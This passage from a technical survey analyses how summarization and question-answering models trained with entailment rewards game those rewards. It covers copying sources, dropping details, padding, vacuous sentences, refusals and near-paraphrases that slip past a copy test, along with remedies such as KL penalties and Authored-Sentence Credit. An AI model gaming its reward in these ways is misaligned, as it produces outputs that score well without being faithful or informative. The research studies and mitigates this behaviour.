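At α = 0.2 the detailed summary is still about twice as likely as the short one. The two are equally likely at α = 0.15, and at α = 0.1 the short one is 3.8 times as likely as the detailed one. So a small change in the penalty can determine which kind of summary the policy usually writes.

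The formula produces this same shift whether the detailed summary contains an error or is accurate but scored too low. In the first case, the shift removes some errors along with the detail, while in the second it only loses information.

When two summaries have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays at ten to one for every α. Training then doesn't remove detail, even though the reward gives no credit for it. This is consistent with the small changes RLEF made on TL;DR.

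These are ideal optima, and training only approximates them. The policy learns from the summaries it samples and uses the same parameters for every article, so a habit of leaving out places may spread to articles where the place was never in doubt. Korbak and colleagues recommend distinguishing between choosing a bad target and approximating a good one badly. If π* favors short summaries, better optimization will make the policy write more of them.

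### Penalty weight and sampling temperature

Roit and colleagues chose their settings from 24 runs of the 11-billion-parameter model, covering eight values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 at three sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the policy samples from its own probabilities. At 0.3, a token that is twice as probable as another comes up about ten times as often. The search took 1,088 chip-days, so tuning the penalty requires much more compute than a single training run.

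On XSum's validation articles, the two settings had these effects:

| Change | Entailment | ROUGE | Length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter penalty | higher | lower | shorter | higher |
| Higher temperature | higher | lower | further from the dataset's average | lower |

α has the expected effects, since a freer policy can drop more invented words and more doubtful details. Roit and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature makes summaries more varied and so moves the policy further from the wording of the references.

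Surprisingly, policies trained at a lower temperature had higher coverage, meaning they used more of the article's words, but lower entailment scores. Sharing more vocabulary with the source is therefore not enough to raise the score, which is some further evidence that these policies did not improve mainly by copying.

Of the two published policies, the one with the light penalty used α = 0.1 and temperature 1, and the one with the stronger penalty used α = 0.2 and temperature 0.3. Both differences favor higher entailment in the first policy, so the gap between their entailment rates is not due to the penalty alone. The two differences have opposite effects on coverage, so changing only α may shift coverage by more than the three points that separate the policies.

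Relative to the supervised model, the policies changed as follows:

| Measure | Stronger penalty | Light penalty | Stronger as a share of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, by the scorer | +19.2 | +30.7 | 63% |
| Q² | +7.3 | +13.8 | 53% |
| Attribution, by human raters | +11.7 | +29.3 | 40% |
| Coverage | +3.2 | +6.1 | 52% |
| Length in words | −1.6 | −4.0 | 39% |
| ROUGE-1 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 15% |

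The stronger penalty led to 39% of the shortening, with 63% of the gain as measured by the scorer but only 40% as measured by the raters. The tradeoff therefore looks favorable on the scorer's measure but not on the raters'. With so few rated summaries, the true share of the gain on the raters' measure could be well above or below 40%. Still, choosing α by the scorer's results alone could make a cautious setting look better than it is.

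### A small model that collapsed

Roit and colleagues also trained T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, using the same settings for each. Entailment rose a lot in all three. The length of the summaries changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references.

They offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may generalize better and so earn a high reward while keeping the penalty low. The protection may instead come from the supervised model, which is always the same size as the policy. A larger supervised model may assign lower probabilities to uninformative or heavily copied summaries, which would increase the penalty for drifting toward them.

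The formula shows how the second reason could work, because an α that preserves detail with a larger model can lose it with a smaller one. In the Mill Bridge example, suppose a small supervised model prefers the detailed summary by three to one instead of ten to one. At α = 0.2, the short summary is then 1.5⁴/3 = 1.7 times as likely as the detailed one, although with the larger model it was half as likely.

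To separate the two explanations, one could train a 220-million-parameter policy with a penalty based on the 11-billion-parameter supervised model, and the reverse. If the small policy's summaries then kept their length, the supervised model was the cause, but if they still collapsed, the cause was the policy. Without any training, one could also cut details out of some summaries and check whether their probability falls more under the larger supervised model than under the smaller one.

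Neither test would rule out two other causes. The small model starts with less faithful summaries, so it has more to gain from leaving things out. The settings may also have been a poor fit for it, since the main search for them used only the largest model.

There is some evidence for that last possibility. Roit and colleagues say that training the small model was unstable, so they used temperature 0.3 for its published run with the light penalty. The summaries from that run were as long as the largest model's. The settings that produced the collapse are less clear, because the values for the two setups are swapped between the paper's text and its list of hyperparameters. But if a lower temperature was enough to prevent the collapse, Roit and colleagues go too far in calling a large model essential for avoiding reward hacking.

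Larger models can drift too. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the XSum policy whose summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers had 770 million parameters and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.03. If the reward was a log-probability, as in RLEF, that weight corresponds to an exponent of about 33, a much lighter penalty than either of RLEF's.

### Harmful and useful departures cost the same

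The penalty for moving away from the supervised model depends only on the probabilities the two models assign, so it discourages changes that correct mistakes as much as changes that introduce them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly address errors in the reward, and that a policy should move away from the supervised model where the improvement is certain.

Keeping the policy close to the supervised model can even favor omitting a detail over correcting it. Suppose that for the Mill Bridge item the supervised model gives the wrong month 40% of the time, no month 50% of the time, and the right month 10% of the time. A good scorer gives 0.05 to the wrong version and 0.95 to each of the other two. Whether α is 0.1 or 0.2, the best policy almost never writes the wrong month, but it omits the month 83% of the time and gives the right one only 17% of the time. Those two versions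 have the same score, so the policy keeps the supervised model's five-to-one ratio between them. Most of the summaries that had the wrong month therefore lose the month instead of getting it right.

The supervised model's other habits persist in the same way. If it often adds a job title that the scorer wrongly accepts, the penalty helps keep the title. If it copies a lot, the penalty can at best hold copying near that level. In Pham and colleagues' long-answer experiments, two models copied more anyway, while two others refused more often. Roit and colleagues list the need for a strong initial summarizer as a limitation of their method.

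### Can the penalty fail completely?

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A policy can then reach a very high average reward while staying almost identical to the starting model. Nearly all of its outputs are unchanged, and a tiny share with extremely high rewards raises the average, so the policy's actual quality may be no better than before.

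For example, suppose the chance that a text from the supervised model has a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, each change requires a KL divergence of about 10.

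This can't happen with RLEF's reward. A log-probability is never above zero, so a policy whose average reward starts at −2 can gain at most 2. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a light-tailed or bounded reward prevents this failure. RLEF's reward has no lower limit, so a few extremely negative scores would let the policy gain a lot with little KL divergence. But the policy would gain by avoiding the summaries that the scorer rejects most strongly, which is the purpose of the reward. The reward for longer answers is the share of accepted sentences, which lies between 0 and 1, so it can't cause this failure either.

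The penalty can still be insufficient when the reward has a ceiling, though. Kwa and colleagues also prove that real quality can rise without limit as the penalty gets lighter, if quality has no upper limit, quality and the reward's error are both light-tailed, and the error is independent of quality. An entailment reward violates the independence condition because it overrates summaries that say too little.

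A reward's error can mislead selection if its spread depends on quality, even when it averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for items of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. The items with the highest rewards are then nearly all middling ones with a large positive error, so selecting more strictly by reward fails to find the excellent ones.

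Even a reward with a ceiling can move the best policy very far from the supervised model when that model's usual summaries all score badly. Suppose every usual summary of a difficult article has an entailment probability of 0.1, and one time in a million the supervised model writes something vague that scores 0.98. At α = 0.1, the usual summaries have a combined weight of 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹, and the vague one has a weight of 10⁻⁶ × 0.98⁹ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. The best policy therefore writes the vague summary more than 99% of the time, but at α = 0.2 it does so less than 1% of the time.

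In practice, the policy might never sample that summary, because RLEF's 20,000 steps with 32 summaries each give it at most 640,000 samples over all articles. But it can still become vaguer by dropping one detail at a time. The penalty is therefore weakest on the articles that the supervised model handles worst, and XSum probably has many of these, since the scorer rejects more than a third of the supervised summaries.

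Eisenstein and colleagues measured what happens as the penalty gets lighter. They trained policies on TL;DR with preference scorers of three sizes and judged the results with a larger scorer. The table gives the average reward from that larger scorer for policies trained with a single scorer, where λ is the weight of the penalty:

| λ | 220M scorer | 770M scorer | 3B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 |
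| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

With the smallest scorer, weakening the penalty below 0.1 makes the policy worse, and at 0.01 it does much worse than under the strongest penalty. With the largest scorer, the weakest penalty still works best. How far a policy can safely move from the supervised model therefore depends on the quality of the scorer. These figures may understate the damage, because the larger scorer learned from the same data as the others and may share their mistakes. The figures also concern human preferences rather than entailment.

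### Supervised training and early stopping

Pasunuru and Bansal had no KL penalty and mixed in the supervised loss instead:

loss = γ · L_RL + (1 − γ) · L_supervised

For the entailment reward they set γ to 0.9999, which gives the supervised loss a weight of one in 10,000. The two losses have different scales, so these weights don't directly measure how much each loss influences training. Still, other choices probably did more to keep the summarizer close to its starting point. They used only 5,000 examples for reinforcement learning, less than 2% of the training data, and a learning rate a hundred times smaller than in the preceding stage.

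A supervised loss makes the reference summaries more probable, while a KL penalty keeps the policy's probabilities close to the supervised model's. This difference may not matter much on CNN/Daily Mail, where the articles mostly support the references. On XSum, a supervised loss would keep training the policy to add facts that the article doesn't contain, but a KL penalty would only preserve the supervised model's existing tendency to do so.

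Stopping training early is another way to keep the policy close to the supervised model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a KL penalty often differs little in effect from stopping once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. At the same divergence from the starting model, the penalty gives a higher measured reward than early stopping, but not a higher true reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues preferred to train each policy roughly to convergence and vary the penalty between runs. They argue that a policy stopped partway through training may not have the highest reward possible at its distance from the starting model. Both positions can be right, since one concerns the true reward and the other the measured reward. If extra measured reward brings no real improvement, early stopping takes less compute.

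Training with an entailment reward would have to stop early, because Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries and Pham and colleagues' unpenalized answers both got shorter soon after training began. The entailment rate can't show when to stop, because it also rose in the small T5 model that collapsed. Summary length, which Roit and colleagues tracked during training, did reveal the collapse, and measuring it takes almost no computation.

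## Changing the reward so that copying and omission do not pay

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move toward copied or empty summaries, but the reward still favors them. Researchers have also tried changing the reward. Some add a term for length or content, some use a second measure to choose training examples, and some give no credit for copied sentences. Most of these changes prevent one way of gaming the reward but still allow another.

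### Multiplying by length

The simplest remedy for omission is to multiply the average entailment score by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's, as Pasunuru and Bansal do. Suppose the reference has 20 words. A five-word summary with a score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.95 × 5/20 ≈ 0.24, while a 20-word summary with a score of 0.70 gets 0.70. Without the length ratio, the five-word summary would get the higher reward.

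The same factor can reward padding. The entailment score is an average over sentences, and multiplying an average by length gives something close to a sum. If all sentences are equally long, any extra sentence raises the reward unless its score is zero. Take a 20-word reference and sentences of ten words each:

| Summary | Sentence scores | Average | Length factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
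| Two good sentences | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| The same and a wrong one | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| The same and a repeat of the first | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 1.30 |

Capping the factor at 1 would lower the last two rewards to 0.60 and 0.87 and remove nearly all the gain from padding.

Pasunuru and Bansal don't report summary lengths, so it's unclear whether their summarizer padded its summaries. The entailment reward raised METEOR, a similarity measure that mostly counts recall, by 1.9 points, but raised ROUGE-1, which balances recall and precision, by only 0.1. Longer summaries would produce this pattern, but so could better rewording, because METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. Their summarizer has a mechanism against repetition, which probably prevented the worst padding.

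Multiplying RLEF's reward by the length ratio would favor shorter summaries, because the reward is the logarithm of a probability and therefore never positive. For a summary half as long as its reference, a reward of −0.10 would rise to −0.05. The equivalent change for RLEF is to add the logarithm of the length ratio. The same summary would then lose 0.69, as much as if its entailment probability had fallen from 1 to 0.5. Either version needs a reference length, and neither discourages copying, because copied words also count toward length.

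### A second reward for content

Length is only a rough measure of content, so Pasunuru and Bansal also reward a summary for including important words from the reference. They trained a small network on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to predict which words in a sentence would answer a question. They then used its predictions to weight the words in ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence between the summary and the reference.

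For example, if the reference is "Mill Bridge will stay shut until March" and the summary is "Mill Bridge will stay shut", ordinary recall is 5/7 = 0.71. If the network gives "March" a weight of 0.8, "Mill" and "Bridge" 0.5 each, and the other four words 0.05 each, weighted recall is 1.15/2.0 = 0.58, so leaving out the month lowers the score more than it does under ordinary recall.

The summarizer trains on the entailment reward in one batch and the content reward in the next. Pasunuru and Bansal prefer this to adding the rewards because it avoids choosing weights. But two small updates in a row have almost the same effect as one update on the sum, so alternating weights the rewards about equally. A reward that varies more between summaries will still have more influence.

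On CNN/Daily Mail, the results were:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| Weighted ROUGE | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| Both, alternating | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Combining the content and entailment rewards gives the best ROUGE scores, but nearly all of the gain comes from the content reward. Adding entailment raises ROUGE-1 by only 0.07. People compared 100 of the combined system's summaries with those of an earlier summarizer that used no reinforcement learning. They rated the new summary more relevant in 55 cases and the old one in 34, and the new one more readable in 54 cases and the old one in 33. "Relevant" covered importance, correctness and lack of repetition together, so we can't tell from these ratings whether faithfulness improved, or which reward was responsible.

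The content reward may also encourage copying a little. When trained on it alone, the summarizer wrote fewer new word runs than with the entailment reward (9.5% against 10.3% for runs of four words). Pasunuru and Bansal suggest that the summarizer copied more names and other important words. The content reward depends on references, as their entailment reward does, so it would be a poor fit for XSum.

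### Balancing several scores

If the reward is a sum of scores, a summary can make up for poor content with high consistency. Multiplying the scores makes this harder. In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) use GRPO with UniEval scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each quality, they subtract the lowest score in the group and add 0.1, then multiply the results. They call this hypervolume optimization because the product is the volume of a box whose sides are the four adjusted scores.

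Here is the calculation for three invented summaries and two of the qualities:

| Summary | Consistency | Relevance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.048 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.38 | 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.076 |
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 |

The sums of the vague and detailed summaries are equal, but the detailed one has the larger product.

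Even with relevance among the four scores, Song and colleagues found that summaries collapsed in length when UniEval was the only reward. They therefore added a length score, 1/(1 + (x/16)²), where x is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (article length divided by summary length) and the average ratio for human summaries. For a 700-word article and an average ratio of 14, the length score is:

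| Summary length | Compression ratio | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 140 | 0.02 |
| 25 words | 28 | 0.57 |
| 50 words | 14 | 1.00 |
| 100 words | 7 | 0.84 |
| 700 words (the whole article) | 1 | 0.60 |

This protects well against collapse but only weakly against copying at length, because it penalizes reproducing the entire article less than writing a summary half as long as usual.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way reached an average UniEval score of 0.943 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.922 for ordinary GRPO and 0.879 before training. On BillSum, a dataset of US bills, ordinary GRPO lowered consistency from 0.843 to 0.823, whereas the product raised it to 0.853. The product therefore balances the scores better. It is less clear whether the summaries improved, because UniEval supplied both the reward and the evaluation, and it is one of the scorers whose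 scores Ramprasad and Wallace raised with empty phrases. Song and colleagues did not measure copying or human preferences.

### Rewarding what a reader could reconstruct

Another way to measure content is to test how much of the source someone could recover from the summary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, use this idea to train a 2-billion-parameter model that summarizes the histories of AI agents, which are records of their searches, code edits and other steps. The reward takes three steps:

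1. The training program divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them.
2. A second, fixed model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible ones.
3. A language model compares each reconstruction with the original. It estimates recall r, the share of the original content that the reconstruction recovered, and precision p, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports.

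The reward is the average of r + p over the hidden blocks, minus 0.1 × (summary length / maximum length).

A vague summary gets a low reward because it doesn't help the second model reconstruct the original. An invented detail can also lower the reward by leading that model to write something that wasn't in the original. The reward doesn't use reference summaries, so flawed ones can't affect it.

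Agents that relied on the trained model's summaries scored 0.48 on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research. With summaries from the same model before training, the score was 0.29, and agents that kept the full history scored 0.52. When the reward was instead a language model's direct rating of the summaries, the score was 0.41. These results are fairly strong evidence that reconstruction measures useful content, since the reward did not depend on success at a later task.

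The weight on the length penalty needs tuning. With a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 instead of 0.1, the summarizer dropped useful information, and with 0.01 it wrote needlessly long summaries. At 0.1, using the whole length allowance instead of half lowers the reward by 0.05, so the longer summary earns a higher reward only if average recall rises by more than that.

This reward does not discourage copying, because a passage is easiest to reconstruct from a copy of itself. It also counts all content, including unimportant details. An agent may need any detail of its history later, but a news reader wants the main facts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on news.

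Rewarding content without checking that the source supports it creates a different problem. *MaxIM*, whose summaries also serve as an agent's memory, argues that a model can earn a reward for predicting later answers by inventing plausible text that points to them. Its reward therefore also includes consistency.

### Choosing training examples with two measures

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality* (Dixit, Wang and Chen, 2023) uses two measures to choose training examples instead of combining them in a reward. In its method, EFactSum, existing summarizers write many candidates for each article, and FactCC sorts them into faithful and unfaithful. EFactSum keeps the faithful candidates with the highest ROUGE scores and the unfaithful ones with the lowest. Training then adds a loss whenever the model fails to give a better candidate a clearly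 higher probability per word than a worse one. The two measures can't conflict because, among the remaining candidates, only the faithful ones resemble the reference.

| Dataset | Summarizer | FactCC | ROUGE-L | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Supervised | 24.3 | 39.3 | 73.5% |
| XSum | EFactSum | 30.5 | 39.5 | 72.0% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Supervised | 49.1 | 39.4 | 99.1% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | EFactSum | 60.7 | 40.9 | 97.9% |

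FactCC scores rose without more copying or a loss of ROUGE. When Dixit and colleagues chose candidates by FactCC alone in a further run on XSum, the FactCC score was nearly the same (29.8) but ROUGE-L fell to 38.3, so the second measure helped. The gain in faithfulness is less certain than the FactCC scores suggest, because they had also used FactCC to select the training examples. The error rate measured by DAE, which they had not used for selection, fell only from 42.6% to 41.7% on XSum.

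ROUGE doesn't reliably prevent vagueness either. In one published example, Goldman Sachs had stopped holding first-round interviews in person. The supervised model's summary wrongly implied that all face-to-face interviews for analyst jobs would end, while EFactSum's stated that the bank "is changing the way it hires students". In another example, the supervised summary named the parties that won two council seats in Edinburgh, while EFactSum's summary mentioned only that there was a by-election.

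Ye and colleagues also filter their DPO pairs with two measures, but both concern faithfulness and neither concerns content. Most of the pairs come from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial summaries at each step and so produces close variants. For BART on XSum, changing the labels or the pairs had these effects:

| Pairs | Labels | AlignScore after training |
|---|---|---|
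| None (starting model) | – | 61.9 |
| Two best from beam search | The more probable summary always wins | 62.0 |
| Two best from beam search | SBERTScore | 71.4 |
| Two best from beam search | SummaC-Conv | 79.7 |
| Two best from beam search | Both measures, disagreements kept | 78.5 |
| Two best from beam search | Both measures, disagreements dropped | 86.6 |
| Best from beam search and a random sample | Both measures, disagreements dropped | 72.0 |

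Dropping disagreements adds 8 points here, and using similar pairs adds almost 15. On TL;DR, however, keeping the disagreements gave slightly better results for BART and for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model.

Requiring two measures to agree removes some labeling errors but can't correct a bias they share. If leaving out a detail raises both scores, the shorter summary ranks higher and the pair stays in the training set. This is consistent with the preference of GPT-4o-mini, the judge, for the starting models' more detailed summaries, although the trained models won 39% to 51% of the comparisons. The judge had instructions to choose the more faithful summary if neither was good, so its prompt wasn't biased toward detail.

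The method can also reward copying, because SBERTScore compares each summary sentence with the most similar source sentence and so gives a copied sentence a perfect score. The similarity of the pairs limits this effect.

### A price on copying

None of these methods penalizes copying directly. The copy penalty that Pham and colleagues tested does, and their formula for the reward suggests how large it should be. As before, ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the rates at which the checker accepts copied and self-written ones. Subtracting λ for each unit of copying gives

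R − λρ = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a − λ)

When λ = s_c − s_a, the last term is zero, so copying no longer changes the reward. Pham and colleagues measured this gap on each model's own answers before training and chose values of λ between 0.071 and 0.123.

A single value of λ can't fit every question. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071, but the gap was about 0.11 on ASQA and 0.04 on RAGTruth, so the penalty was too small for ASQA and too large for RAGTruth. The gap also changes as the policy learns. A more serious problem in practice is that the penalty lowers the reward for copying without raising it for good paraphrases, and Qwen3.5-9B turned to refusing during training.

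### Authored-Sentence Credit

The method Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests. It must not count as copied under the five-word rule, it must not be vacuous, and the checker must give a probability p above 0.5 that the passages support it. A sentence that fails any test gets zero. One that passes all three gets a graded credit,

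φ(p) = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 = 1 + log₂ p

which is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.26 at 0.6, 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. An ordinary accept-or-reject reward treats a sentence at 0.51 like one at 0.99.

ASC then standardizes the credits over all sentences in the group, as the per-sentence version of GRPO does with its rewards of 1 and 0. The rest of GRPO, including the KL penalty, stays the same.

Suppose the question is "Why is Mill Bridge closed?", the passage is the Mill Bridge item, and the policy writes two answers of three sentences. With invented checker probabilities, three versions of GRPO would treat the sentences as follows:

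| Answer | Sentence | p | ASC credit | ASC advantage | Whole-answer advantage | Per-sentence advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The council closed Mill Bridge in November after engineers found cracks in two of its supports." (copied) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.97 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| 1 | "Mill Bridge is closed." (vacuous) | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| 1 | "Drivers should be able to use it again in spring." | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.12 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
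| 2 | "Engineers discovered that two supports had cracked." | 0.95 | 0.93 | +1.31 | −1.00 | +0.45 |
| 2 | "The closure will last about four months." | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.47 | −1.00 | +0.45 |
| 2 | "The bridge dates from 1894." (unsupported) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −2.24 |

Both older versions reinforce the copied and vacuous sentences, and the whole-answer version also discourages the two good sentences in the second answer. ASC reinforces only the three supported sentences that the policy wrote in its own words and that add information beyond the question.

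Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative whenever some other sentence receives credit. Deleting a bad sentence is also no longer rewarded. Without the sentence about 1894, the mean credit would rise from 0.39 to 0.47, and the advantage of the sentence about cracked supports would fall from 1.31 to 1.13.

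ASC ranks an accurately quoted sentence the same as an invented one, so a model that can't safely paraphrase a difficult sentence has no reason to quote it instead of guessing. A supported sentence can also lose probability if its credit is below average. At p = 0.6, a sentence in this group would have a credit of 0.26 and a negative advantage.

### Results of Authored-Sentence Credit

Averaged over the five question-answering datasets, the four models changed as follows:

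| Model | Self-written sentences with errors | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28 → 22% | 28 → 13% | 4.9 → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30 → 24% | 26 → 13% | 5.3 → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38 → 25% | 24 → 14% | 4.7 → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40 → 25% | 20 → 14% | 4.3 → 2.5% |

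With ASC, the models made fewer errors and wrote slightly longer answers. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals all fell, and exact match on ASQA stayed within about one point of the starting models. On both Llama models, the simple per-sentence reward had a slightly lower error rate than ASC (10.7% and 14.7%), but it also increased copying and left the number of supported self-written sentences almost unchanged.

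To find out which parts matter, Pham and colleagues changed one at a time for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Version | Errors | Supported self-written sentences | Copy share | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21% | 19% |
| Whole-answer advantage | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25% | 18% |
| Accept-or-reject credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 21% | 13% |

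Without the copy test, copying rises above its level before training, which is the clearest result in the table. The evidence for graded credit is weaker. Graded credit lowers errors on all five datasets, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 points, less than the 1.1-point difference on ASQA between two runs of full ASC with different random seeds.

A language model counted the errors in both tables, so the human check is important. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators judged one sentence that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself before training and one that it wrote itself after ASC, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported. This confirms a reduction, but the relative drop of 25% is smaller than the 38% that the language model's counts showed for Llama-3.1-8B on the full ELI5 set.

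Whole answers improved less than individual sentences. Two language models compared each ASC answer with the starting model's, and ASC won 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. ASC's answers contained 46.8% of the key points in the reference answers, compared with 45.0% for the starting model's. Annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the starting model's in 12, with the rest tied. If annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. They also preferred ASC to ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty, 28 to 14, a split less likely to be due to chance. ASC probably makes sentences more reliable without making answers worse, which was not clearly true of the other rewards that Pham and colleagues tested.

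### Paraphrases, refusals and summaries

The copy test compares strings, so small substitutions can defeat it. "The council shut Mill Bridge in November once engineers found cracks in a pair of its supports" has no five-word match with the source and counts as entirely self-written. Pham and colleagues looked for signs that policies had learned to do this and found none. Very close paraphrases became less common in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, and fewer sentences fell just below the copying threshold. But each policy trained for only one pass through 3,689 questions, and the checker still gives higher scores to wording close to the source, so policies might learn to make these substitutions with longer training.

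ASC also discourages justified refusals, since a refusal gets no credit if the checker finds it unsupported or vacuous. The trained models answered most of the questions that the starting models had rightly declined because the passages didn't contain the answer. When a language model compared the responses to these questions, it usually chose the refusal, giving ASC only 32% of the wins. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

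Nobody has yet reported testing ASC on summarization. Refusals matter little in that task, but other parts of ASC would need changes. The vacuity test requires a question, which a summarizer doesn't have. A headline could replace it, but if the headline is "Mill Bridge shut over cracks", the summary's most important sentence, which reports the closure, would count as vacuous. The copy test would rarely matter on XSum, because summarizers there seldom copy five words in a row.

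Leaving details out of a sentence would also still raise the reward, because graded credit rises with even a small gain in the probability that the source supports the sentence. ASC would therefore need a separate measure of content, such as reconstruction, for one-sentence summaries, where omission is the main side effect.
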